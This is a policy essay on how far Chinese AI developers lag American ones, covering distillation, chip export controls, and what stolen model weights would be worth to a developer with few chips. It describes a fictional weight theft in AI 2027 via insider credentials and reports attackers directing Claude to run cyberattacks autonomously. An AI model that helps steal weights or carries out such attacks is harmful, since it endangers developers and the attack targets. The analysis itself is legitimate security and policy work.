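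Tom's Hardware gives no source or calculation for its forecast that the Chinese lag will grow from 3–6 months to as many as 9. It also attributes GLM-5.5's delay to the chip shortage, citing Reuters. But Reuters' source blamed the existing delay partly on distillation safeguards and mentioned chips as a possible cause of further delay. This account is plausible because the chip rule was a week old and gave existing operators until February to comply.

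An average lag of nine months is still plausible. The average is roughly the lag at release plus half the time between releases. If each Moonshot model came out three months behind the leader, about what Raschka measured for Kimi K3, and no other Chinese developer released anything as good, the average lag would be six months with a release every six months and nine months with a release every twelve. Smaller updates and other Chinese developers' models would bring both averages down.

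A lag of that length might also have appeared without any new restrictions. In July, scaling01 estimated from trend lines that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a lag of just under nine months. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score at the time, so that level was also an estimate. But if a Chinese model reaches it nine or eleven months after the announcement, analysts shouldn't attribute all of the longer lag to the autumn measures.

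### Telling the two causes apart

Suppose the lag does grow from six months to nine. Analysts would then know the lag under two of the four possible combinations:

| | Outputs easy to distil | Outputs hard to distil |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas chips available | 6 months | Unknown |
| Overseas chips restricted | Unknown | 9 months |

Either the defences against distillation or the chip rule could have added all three months. Their effects could also depend on each other. Distillation saves computation, so a company that loses either distillation or computing power can partly compensate with the other, and losing both could hurt far more than losing one. But Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, in which case the chip rule would also reduce distillation. If one measure changes the effect of the other, it makes little sense to divide the three months between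 them.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that less distillation should soon hurt the refinement that produces intermediate updates, while less computing should hurt the long training runs for new flagships. Z.ai released an intermediate update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while its flagship was late. By Chan's reasoning, this points to a shortage of computing, but Reuters' source blamed distillation safeguards at least in part. Scores for models before and after refinement would be more informative than release dates. If Chinese base models kept pace and only the finished models fell behind, less distillation would be the more likely cause.

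Comparing companies could also help, because they don't all depend on the same things. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese ones. Dividing Anthropic's September totals by the days they cover gives a crude measure of how much each company distils:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude per day | Reliance on overseas Nvidia chips |
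|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1.6 million | Higher |
| DeepSeek | 860,000 | Lower |
| Moonshot | 250,000 | Higher |
| Z.ai | 56,000 | Lower |

Distillation is the likelier cause if Alibaba and DeepSeek slow down most, and chips are the likelier cause if Alibaba and Moonshot do. But four companies with a few major releases a year make a very small sample, and one failed training run could produce either pattern. The daily figures are also poor measures of dependence. Z.ai has the lowest, yet Reuters' source linked its flagship's delay to distillation safeguards. Records of the data and chips Chinese companies used in training would be better evidence, but the companies have little reason to publish them.

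The months before the February deadline might give a cleaner comparison, since the defences were already in place and existing operators could still rent out chips. But some companies may have acted before the deadline. Moonshot had reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia by late November. Researchers would also have to measure the lag before and after with the same tests, and allow for any change in American developers' pace.

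An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A developer could train the same model with and without a stronger model's answers, at each of two levels of computation, then test all four versions on private benchmarks. American companies could do this on a small scale with their own models. The results would show how much computation the answers replace, and whether the answers matter more when chips are scarce.

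## What a stolen model is worth to a developer short of chips

A chip shortage slows a follower down, which gives it more reason to steal a finished model. But the shortage also limits what the follower can do with the model, because stolen weights have to run on the thief's own hardware. Suppose a Chinese developer copies an unreleased American model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is a convenient stand-in because anyone can download it and several companies have published what it takes to run.

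### What the file saves and what it leaves out

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the training run. For a developer short of chips, not having to tie up hardware may matter more than the money saved. Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Running a model is less demanding. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of estimates made by different methods, suggests that China may have plenty of chips for running models but too few good ones to train the next generation quickly. A theft would therefore spare Chinese developers from tying up their scarcest chips.

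The thief still needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3's weights take up only 1.56 terabytes, but all of them have to be in the chips' own memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so the rest must be loaded too.

Estimates of how many chips one copy of Kimi K3 needs range from eight to at least 64. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used program for running models, reports that the model "can barely fit" on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s for one copy. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). The smallest setups can hold the model but have little memory left for users' text, so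 they can't serve many people at once.

Software can also be a problem. Kimi K3 keeps track of earlier text in two different ways at once, and vLLM's developers had to redesign part of their program to handle this. vLLM (2026) describes working with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD before the weights came out. Even so, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports that a version of vLLM failed because of a memory bug, though the model ran with another program. A thief would have no help from the developer unless it also stole the developer's software, which might not suit the thief's chips. Google, for instance, does most of its computing on its own TPU chips, which ChinaTalk says are nonexistent in China.

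The weights also do not explain how to build the next model, but the methods for building it may be easier to steal. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumes that the most important insights a leading developer gains in a month would fill about 10 kilobytes, and he counts the loss of one kilobyte of them as a serious leak. The weights in his forecast fill about two terabytes. Dean describes the difference as a factor of around a million, but two terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte.

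### Bare weights without the code

Opinions differ widely on what a thief could do with the weights alone. Participants in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* considered an unreleased model about which nothing was public. One thought that the file would reveal a lot, because it lists every block of weights with its size and probably a descriptive name, and that a thief could then try the standard options for whatever was missing and see which worked best. Another guessed that the work could take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas had gone into the model. He recalled that getting Google's open Gemma model to work properly had taken a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

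These are guesses, and the higher one applies to an unlikely kind of theft. The same participant thought that anyone able to take the weights could very likely take important parts of the code too, and another said that working out the architecture would then not be too hard. RAND and Banerjee also expect the weights to reveal much of the architecture. A delay of some weeks or months seems more plausible than a file nobody can use, but even that delay matters when the whole gain is six months.

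### Ord's argument

Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) argues that stolen weights are worth less if progress comes mainly from longer reasoning. Ord wrote it soon after reports that much larger training runs had brought only modest gains, and after OpenAI showed that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics the longer it reasoned.

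Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much computation on each task. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the computation used on each task. If the thief used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models, this computation would account for most of the total cost and would cost far more than the training the thief had avoided.

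His rule of thumb makes it possible to put numbers on this:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

Spending 100 times as much on inference (two orders of magnitude) is worth as much as spending about 25 times as much on training (1.4 orders of magnitude). By this rule, a model that costs $2.5 billion to train and $1 per task to run should be about as capable as one that costs $100 million to train and $100 per task to run. The table shows what a thief would pay to use each model and how much of the total cost the theft would save.

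| Tasks the thief runs | $2.5 billion to train, $1 a task | $100 million to train, $100 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Pays $10,000, saves over 99% | Pays $1 million, saves 99% |
| 10 million | Pays $10 million, saves over 99% | Pays $1 billion, saves 9% |

So Ord's point about running costs applies to a thief who uses the model heavily. A light user avoids nearly all the cost with either model, though with the second it avoids only $100 million.

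The stolen model also saves fewer months, because a follower can afford the cheaper training run sooner. If training costs fall 3.9-fold a year, the low rate used earlier, a 25-fold difference in cost equals 28 months of waiting. At the high rate of 26-fold a year, it equals 12 months. The follower would still have to learn how to make a model use long reasoning well, which Ord notes takes substantial research.

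The argument works only if the extra computation happens when people use the model. Ord also considers a future in which it happens during training, as it did with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched for better moves than its first guess, DeepMind trained it to guess those moves immediately, and the cycle repeated. A language model could likewise learn to give immediately an answer that it once had to reason out at length. The weights would then contain the results of all that computation, and whoever stole them would get those results without doing the computation.

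Developers do both, and there is little evidence on the balance. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. This shift fits Ord's scenario, but it could equally reflect growth in the number of users rather than in the computation each answer takes.

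*America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, by Hashim, quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that protecting weights from a state would take "extreme" measures that seem incompatible with developing AI quickly. If Ord is right, the weights those measures would protect are also less valuable.

### When a few copies are enough

A state does not have to run a stolen model on the scale of a commercial service. A single AI agent can do the work of "dozens or more hackers", according to an expert quoted by The Cipher Brief about an operation in which the attackers had instructed Claude to carry out attacks on its own. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack costs about $85, so a thousand would cost about $85,000. A weapons laboratory with a few hard questions might need even less computing.

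Ord observes that users can spend 1,000 times the normal amount of computation on one deep problem and the normal amount on everything else. A thief with few chips could likewise concentrate them on the tasks it cares about most. Many methods of using extra computation stop helping after a point, which limits this strategy.

A developer short of chips would find it harder to use a stolen model to help build its next one. One way to do so is distillation. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distilling an American model through its public service spares Chinese developers' own chips, because the American company's computers produce the answers. A thief would have to produce the answers itself, but the computing required looks manageable. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported is Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, they would come to about 1.5 trillion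 tokens. ChinaTalk assumes that one Nvidia H100 chip produces roughly 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 2,600 chips could produce them all in a month, or 26,000 chips if the stolen model ran ten times more slowly. The thief could then train a smaller, weaker model that needs fewer chips to run.

The rest of AI research uses far more computing. A stolen model can propose experiments and write the code, but the developer still needs chips to run them and to train a successor.

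### How many copies China could run

ChinaTalk estimated China's stock of AI chips by adding up purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rentals. It expressed the total in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's arithmetic speed with that of an H100:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
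| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 14% of Epoch AI's estimate for the world.

The next table shows how many copies of the model three stocks of chips could run, both at Moonshot's recommended 64 chips per copy and at the 16 H200s that the user reported were enough. (An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but has more memory.) The small stock is 750 H100s, roughly where the November 2026 American rule on rented chips begins to apply. The medium stock is an arbitrary 20,000. In each case the thief gains six months, and each 64-chip copy is worth one unit a month more than a copy of the thief's next-best model.

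| Stock of chips | Copies at 64 chips | Copies at 16 chips | Value of six months if every 64-chip copy counts | Value if only the first ten count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 11 | 46 | 66 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 312 | 1,250 | 1,872 | 60 |
| 2.8 million | 43,750 | 175,000 | 262,500 | 60 |

The same six months are worth about 4,000 times as much to the largest user as to the smallest if every copy is equally useful, but the same to both if ten copies are enough. Ord's argument describes a thief closer to the first case, while a hacking unit may be closer to the second. Most uses probably fall in between, where each further copy is useful but less so than the one before.

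One copy can also do the work of more than one worker, because it can handle many requests at once and is fast even when serving a single user. The vLLM project measured single-user speeds of 118 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts the next few tokens in advance. Those speeds amount to about 10 million and 32 million tokens a day.

The national figure of 43,750 copies is an upper limit, because most of the chips it counts are in use for other work, in transit or waiting to be installed. A thief would also be unlikely to run stolen weights on rented machines abroad, where the owners might notice. Excluding those machines reduces the figure to about 28,000 copies. Also excluding Chinese-made chips, which may not deliver their advertised performance, leaves about 14,000.

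Counting in H100-equivalents understates what some chips can do. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 3,500 copies of the model. But ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 is counted as one H100, the H20s alone could run more than 23,000 copies.

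The total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on how much work the chips do, also came to 2.8 million, but it assumes that a fifth of them are working at any given moment. If the share were a tenth, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were three-tenths, 1.9 million. An April 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips alone at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the Chinese total. That implies a total of about two million, or 31,000 copies of the model. The stock has probably grown since then.

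A state could therefore probably run enough copies of a stolen model for hacking or weapons research, even if these estimates are several times too high. For most other purposes, the victim would still have the advantage of more computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Google holds around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A Chinese company with 20,000 chips that stole OpenAI's best model could run only a small fraction as many copies as OpenAI could.

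### How a shortage changes the value of a theft

A developer with fewer chips takes longer to match the leader on its own, so stealing the leader's model gains it more months. But it can run fewer copies of the model during those months. A measured lag reflects the extra months but not the smaller number of copies. Anyone who assumes that a secret's value rises in proportion to the lag will therefore overestimate what a developer short of chips would gain from theft, unless that developer needs only a few copies.

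The earlier formula for how long a follower must wait combines the two effects. Suppose distillation cuts the follower's cost fivefold and the cost of an equal model falls 3.9-fold a year. A follower that can spend a tenth as much as the leader can run 1,000 copies of the stolen model, and one with half that budget can run 500.

| Leader's spending compared with the follower's means | Months the theft gains | Copies | Copy-months if every copy counts | Copy-months if only ten count |
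|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 6.1 | 1,000 | 6,100 | 61 |
| 20 times | 12.2 | 500 | 6,100 | 122 |
| 40 times | 18.3 | 250 | 4,600 | 183 |

If every additional copy adds value, the theft is worth most to a mid-sized follower, one that can spend about a fourteenth as much as the leader. A richer follower would soon have had an equal model anyway, and a poorer one cannot do much with what it steals. If ten copies are enough, the theft is worth more to poorer followers. Guesses about distillation and falling costs affect the exact figures but not these two patterns.

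The longest waits in the table are overestimates, because a developer with few chips can download open-weight models from developers with more. The date when it would have had an equally good model without the theft then depends mainly on how many chips are available to the publisher of the best open model, which was Moonshot at the end of 2026. If the limits on rented chips delay Moonshot's next flagship model, stolen weights become more valuable even to a criminal group that has never rented chips.

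A thief with few chips may also be unable to run the free alternative, an open model. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla described Kimi K3 as open, but said most of those who have it can't run it. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone with a single chip is therefore much further behind than the usual four months. But stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would not help them, because it would not fit on the chip.

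### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the best-known fictional account of such a theft. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing, close to the 14% that ChinaTalk's estimate implies, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence already steals OpenBrain's methods regularly but expects perhaps only one chance at the weights. Its leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

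In the AI 2027 scenario, China uses an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2, a file of about three terabytes, in February 2027. The thieves copy roughly 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers, finishing in less than two hours. The Chinese developer DeepCent then "scrambles" to get the model running efficiently, so the scenario does not treat the model as useful from the day it is stolen.

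AI 2027 values the weights by how much they speed up AI research. In its scenario, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on methods 50% faster in early 2026, and China could speed up its own research "by nearly 50%" by stealing it. China would get almost the full benefit with far fewer chips. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 can double OpenBrain's pace and Agent-2 can triple it.

The gain, measured in months of research, is smaller than a tripling suggests. If DeepCent used Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain does and would otherwise have needed six months to match it, it would do 18 months' worth of research in that time. Without the theft, its best model would resemble the Agent-1 of mid-2026, which speeds up research between 1.5 and 2 times, so it would have done 9 to 12 months' worth. The theft therefore adds 6 to 9 months of research, compared with 28 in the earlier example of a fivefold speedup,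 where the thief had no comparable model of its own.

Even 6 to 9 months may be too high an estimate for a country with so few chips. At the time of the theft, China has 40% of its AI computing in one protected zone. If China still has 12% of the world's total, the zone has about 5%, though a summary on the AI 2027 website puts it at 10% and compares it to a single top American laboratory. OpenBrain has three huge data centres running copies of Agent-2 to produce training data, and by March it has a successor, Agent-3. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but these speed up its overall progress on methods only fourfold, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. That assumption favours the thief, DeepCent, because having far fewer copies than OpenBrain would then slow DeepCent less than the difference in numbers suggests.

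In the scenario, Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. It regularly steals American methods but can do little with them without a serious AI project of its own. The Soviet bomb programme faced a similar limit when it had the American design but not yet enough plutonium.

The authors have since corrected parts of the forecast. In July 2025 they reported that their median date for a "superhuman coder", a system that outdoes the best human programmers at lower cost, was now a year and a half later. In November they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median was somewhat later. In December they replaced a graph with an incorrectly generated curve, and noted that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 when the scenario came out. They did not revise the theft itself, but its value comes almost entirely from how much Agent-2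 speeds up research. If such models arrive later, a thief in February 2027 would get a weaker model and gain less from each month of having it.

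## What the American lead over China is worth in policy and in war

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US restrictions on exporting closed model weights and tied them to the strength of the best open-weight models. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule four months later, before any exporter had to comply. Since then, the debate has turned to how the United States could use a lead of some months. It could slow down to make AI safer, bargain with China, or get new models to its armed forces first, and the value of the lead differs for each purpose.

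### The export rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Officials expected advanced models to help foreign armies, intelligence services and hackers, and to make it easier for amateurs to develop chemical or biological weapons. They also expected the same models to bring large benefits in the hands of vetted users, so the rule sorted recipients by country.

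The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS treated the number of operations as a reasonable stand-in for performance. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive these weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards. Anyone else would need a licence, which BIS would presumptively deny. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

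The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). This second exemption fits the accounting in months, because a closed model's protection ends once an open-weight model surpasses it. If BIS had compared models by their ECI scores, for example, GPT-5 would have stayed under control for 8.4 months, until Kimi K2.6 passed it.

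But BIS compared models by the computation needed to train them, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), and computation is a poor measure of capability when methods keep improving. Perkins Coie describes the exemption as covering closed models trained with fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the best open model. If the best open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the low estimate given earlier, an equal model would take only 0.67 × 10²⁶ a year later. If BIS had kept updating the minimum, it would soon have fallen below the 10²⁶ at which the control began, and the exemption would no longer have exempted any model from the control. A company could then have needed a licence to export a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations even if a better one was free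 to download. A more efficient developer could have built the best model in the world with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and exported it without a licence.

The exemption for open models also gave some developers a reason to publish. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a country outside the favoured group could escape American control of a model trained on American chips by releasing its weights. Each strong model released this way would have made equally good closed weights less worth stealing.

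The rule would have done little to prevent theft because it worked by requiring export licences, which thieves would ignore. Its security standards might have helped, but they applied to weights that companies sent abroad under the exception for allies. The threshold for coverage was also roughly double the computation used for the most advanced models of the time, and WilmerHale reports that BIS believed no existing model met it.

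BIS also had to decide how far behind it wanted other countries to be. Companies from most of the world could apply to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS set these limits one generation behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. The length of a generation varies, so the same limit could have preserved a short lead or a long one.

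On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it. A year later it had not done so, and the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor. BIS planned to finish rescinding the rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The rule is therefore evidence of how officials thought about the value of weights, but not of whether such a control would have preserved the lead.

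### The claim of a 12-to-24-month lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, says the United States is "at least several months" ahead of China and could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. For that to happen, the American government would have to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. With a lead that long, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

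The argument depends on the American advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic doubts that better methods can make up for such a shortage, because researchers find them by running experiments, which also take chips. As models do more of the research, Anthropic expects the side with more chips to improve its methods faster too.

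The formula used earlier for a follower's wait gives a rough check on the 12 to 24 months. Take 11 as the ratio between what the leader spends and what the follower can afford:

| Saving from distillation | Wait if costs fall 3.9-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 26-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 9 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 5 months |

Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if distillation nearly stops and the computing power needed to match a model falls slowly. If it falls fast, the lead would be shorter than 12 months even if distillation stopped completely. The actual wait could also be shorter than the table shows, because the calculation holds the follower's computing power fixed while China keeps adding chips, and because one Chinese developer could use a large share of the country's chips on a single model.

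Part of the jump from "several months" to 12 or more may come from measuring the lead differently. Estimates of the current lead are mostly backward-looking, whereas the wait until 2029 or 2030 is forward-looking. For GPT-5, the backward-looking lead was about four months and the forward-looking lead was more than eight. On a forward-looking measure, the 2025 lead was already closer to Anthropic's target than its "several months" suggests.

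Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to look for independent estimates of the 11-fold ratio and of how much distillation contributes.

### The lead as time to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give developers "breathing room".

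The length of the slowdown depends on how much the leader slows. If the follower keeps improving at the leader's old pace, and the leader continues at a fraction *f* of that pace, then:

*months until the follower draws level = lead ÷ (1 − f)*

| Leader's pace | A 6-month lead lasts | An 18-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 months | 18 months |
| Half | 12 months | 36 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 72 months |

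A modest slowdown can therefore last for years even with today's lead. It may last longer than the table suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. They could keep distilling the models already on sale, but once they caught up they would have no better model to learn from. But a theft could end the slowdown as soon as the thief got the model running, and a developer that guards its best weights badly may already have lost the lead it is relying on.

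The United States cannot use the same lead both to slow down and to keep a lasting military advantage. If it stops for six months to test its models and China catches up, the testing may have been well worth doing, but the advantage is gone. In its paper, Anthropic hopes that a large lead would deter China, make room for safety work and strengthen the American position in talks. A two-year lead might be enough for more than one of these, but a six-month lead probably would not.

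Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody says how large the lead has to be. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. Qian asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer. The proposed policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. If so, people can always argue for getting further ahead before slowing down, however large the measured lag.

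Qian thinks the problem is more one of psychology than of capability. Evaluations keep finding Chinese models months behind, yet people point to some other Chinese strength that might soon reverse the order. Qian doubts that the three supposed advantages in building models would matter much during a slowdown:

- Talent: of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.
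- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and cheap power cannot replace missing chips.
- Data: Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, text. Improvement increasingly depends on specialised training data, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is young.

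These points are persuasive about the next year or two, but less reassuring about a slowdown of several years, in which China could build more chip factories and train more specialists. Someone who fears the worst case may still want a margin, because estimates of the lag for a single model can differ by half a year.

Qian's question may be answerable, but only by starting from the safety work rather than from China. If a developer needs four months to test a new model and fix the problems it finds, and estimates of its lead run from four to eight months, it has time for the work even if the lowest estimate is right. Anyone who demands a 24-month lead would need to list the work that takes 24 months.

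### Whether better security calms a race or sharpens it

Weak security could take away the time the United States has to slow down, before anybody has decided how to use it. Suppose an American company builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast. It built the model to sell, so it has ordinary commercial security, and China steals the weights. The American government then takes over the company's security, but China now has the same research tool. To stay ahead, the United States has to rush towards far more powerful systems. If strong security had been in place before the model existed, the United States would have kept a larger lead, could have waited longer before building those systems, and would have had more to offer in negotiations.

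The gain can be larger than the expected lag suggests, because a cautious government plans for the worst case. In this invented example, the leader needs eight months at full speed to get from its current model to a far more powerful one:

| | Rival steals the current model | Rival has to build its own |
|---|---|---|
| Time the rival needs to get the current model | None | 12 to 24 months |
| Time it then needs to reach the more powerful one | 6 to 60 months | 6 to 60 months |
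| Shortest time the leader must plan for | 6 months | 18 months |

Without a theft, the leader has at least ten months to spare, but after one it cannot be sure of finishing first even if it does no safety testing. The rival may be so short of chips that it would have needed years to finish, but the leader doesn't know that, so it loses the ten months anyway.

The opposite view is that strong security could make a race worse. A state that can steal its rival's models also knows how good they are. If it is shut out, it has to guess, and even a 30% chance that the rival is far ahead may frighten it into spending much more on its own programme. The rival sees this and spends more too. On this view, espionage partly serves the same purpose as inspections in nuclear arms control. Easy theft could also reduce the reward for racing, since a developer gains little from being first if others catch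 up almost at once.

The comparison with inspections has a weakness, because an inspector can count warheads without acquiring any, while a spy who copies the weights acquires the model. If that model speeds up AI research, the spy's country can use it to start developing the next one. The argument about rewards is also doubtful while companies build models mainly to sell them, because the risk of theft by a foreign state has so far done little to discourage these companies.

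The atomic case doesn't support the hope that espionage calms a race either. The Soviet Union had agents inside Los Alamos from 1944, and knowing exactly how far ahead the Americans were gave Stalin a reason to hurry. He made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

A leader could instead let its rival query its best model under supervision, which would reveal the model's abilities without giving away the weights. But the rival could not easily tell whether this was the leader's best model or whether the leader had weakened it. Until someone solves that problem, early security seems the better choice for models that can speed up research. Theft of other models changes the balance between the two countries less, so both arguments matter less for them.

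### Why a month has no fixed value

Every argument so far treats a month as a fixed amount of progress. How much a month covers depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every *d* months, then a leader's model can handle tasks longer than its follower's by a factor of:

*factor = 2^(lead ÷ d)*

| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
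|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The leader's advantage can therefore grow even as the lag shrinks. If the lag falls from eight months to six while the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the advantage rises from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in his newsletter post *On Kimi K3*, where he says the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six.

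In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that one side could gain a decisive advantage even if AI does not leap ahead overnight. If progress becomes fast enough, a lead of an ordinary number of months can mean a huge difference in capability.

The obvious reply is that followers may speed up as well. If everyone's research becomes twice as fast, a follower that needed eight months to catch up will need four, and the gap in capability stays the same. The lead grows only if something in the process of catching up does not accelerate. Say that six of the eight months are research and the other two go on things that AI cannot hurry, such as getting chips delivered and installed:

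| Speed of research | Time to catch up | Progress the leader makes in that time, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 months | 8 |
| Twice as fast | 5 months | 10 |
| Four times as fast | 3.5 months | 14 |

The lag falls by more than half, yet the gap nearly doubles. Anyone watching only the lag would conclude that China was catching up.

The example assumes that both sides get the same acceleration. If the acceleration comes from the leader's own model, the follower can get it only by building an equally capable model, buying access or stealing the weights. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models in their own research, so selling access gives them some of the acceleration.

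A larger factor in task length does not always bring a larger advantage. A model that can work alone for 16 hours is no more useful than one that can manage four if the job takes two, but if the job takes ten, the difference may decide whether it gets done. So the value of a month's lead can jump when a model first becomes good enough for an important task, then fall once the follower's model is good enough too. Percentage leads are no better a measure. Elbaum cites a fall in the American lead on the Arena leaderboard from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% as a sign of weakening leadership, but the figures do not show whether either gap mattered for any military task.

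### Early access for the Pentagon

In June 2026, in the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks, Elbaum proposed giving the American armed forces extra months by letting them have new models before the public does. The Pentagon already has agreements to run leading models on classified networks with no outside connection, where nobody can distil them. But it builds its systems on models that are also sold to the public, so Elbaum worries that China will have distilled a model before the Pentagon has built it into any system.

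Under his plan, Pentagon staff would work inside the leading AI companies and learn months ahead what the next models could do. If they saw a big military advance coming, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public release. The National Security Council would authorise the delay, and the government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" for the sales it lost.

An executive order has already set up a weaker, voluntary version, which lets the federal government use certain advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Its purpose is security, and Elbaum would extend it to gaining a military advantage. He also cites Project Glasswing as evidence that companies will accept staggered releases.

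Elbaum anticipates the objection that a short period of exclusive use is worth little, since Chinese companies can start distilling a model within days of its release. He replies that American developers release a new model every four to six months. If the armed forces get each one early, they will be putting the next model into service by the time China has copied and deployed the last. That works only if the armed forces can keep up with the releases, and Elbaum himself writes that the Pentagon's testing can't match the pace at which companies update their models.

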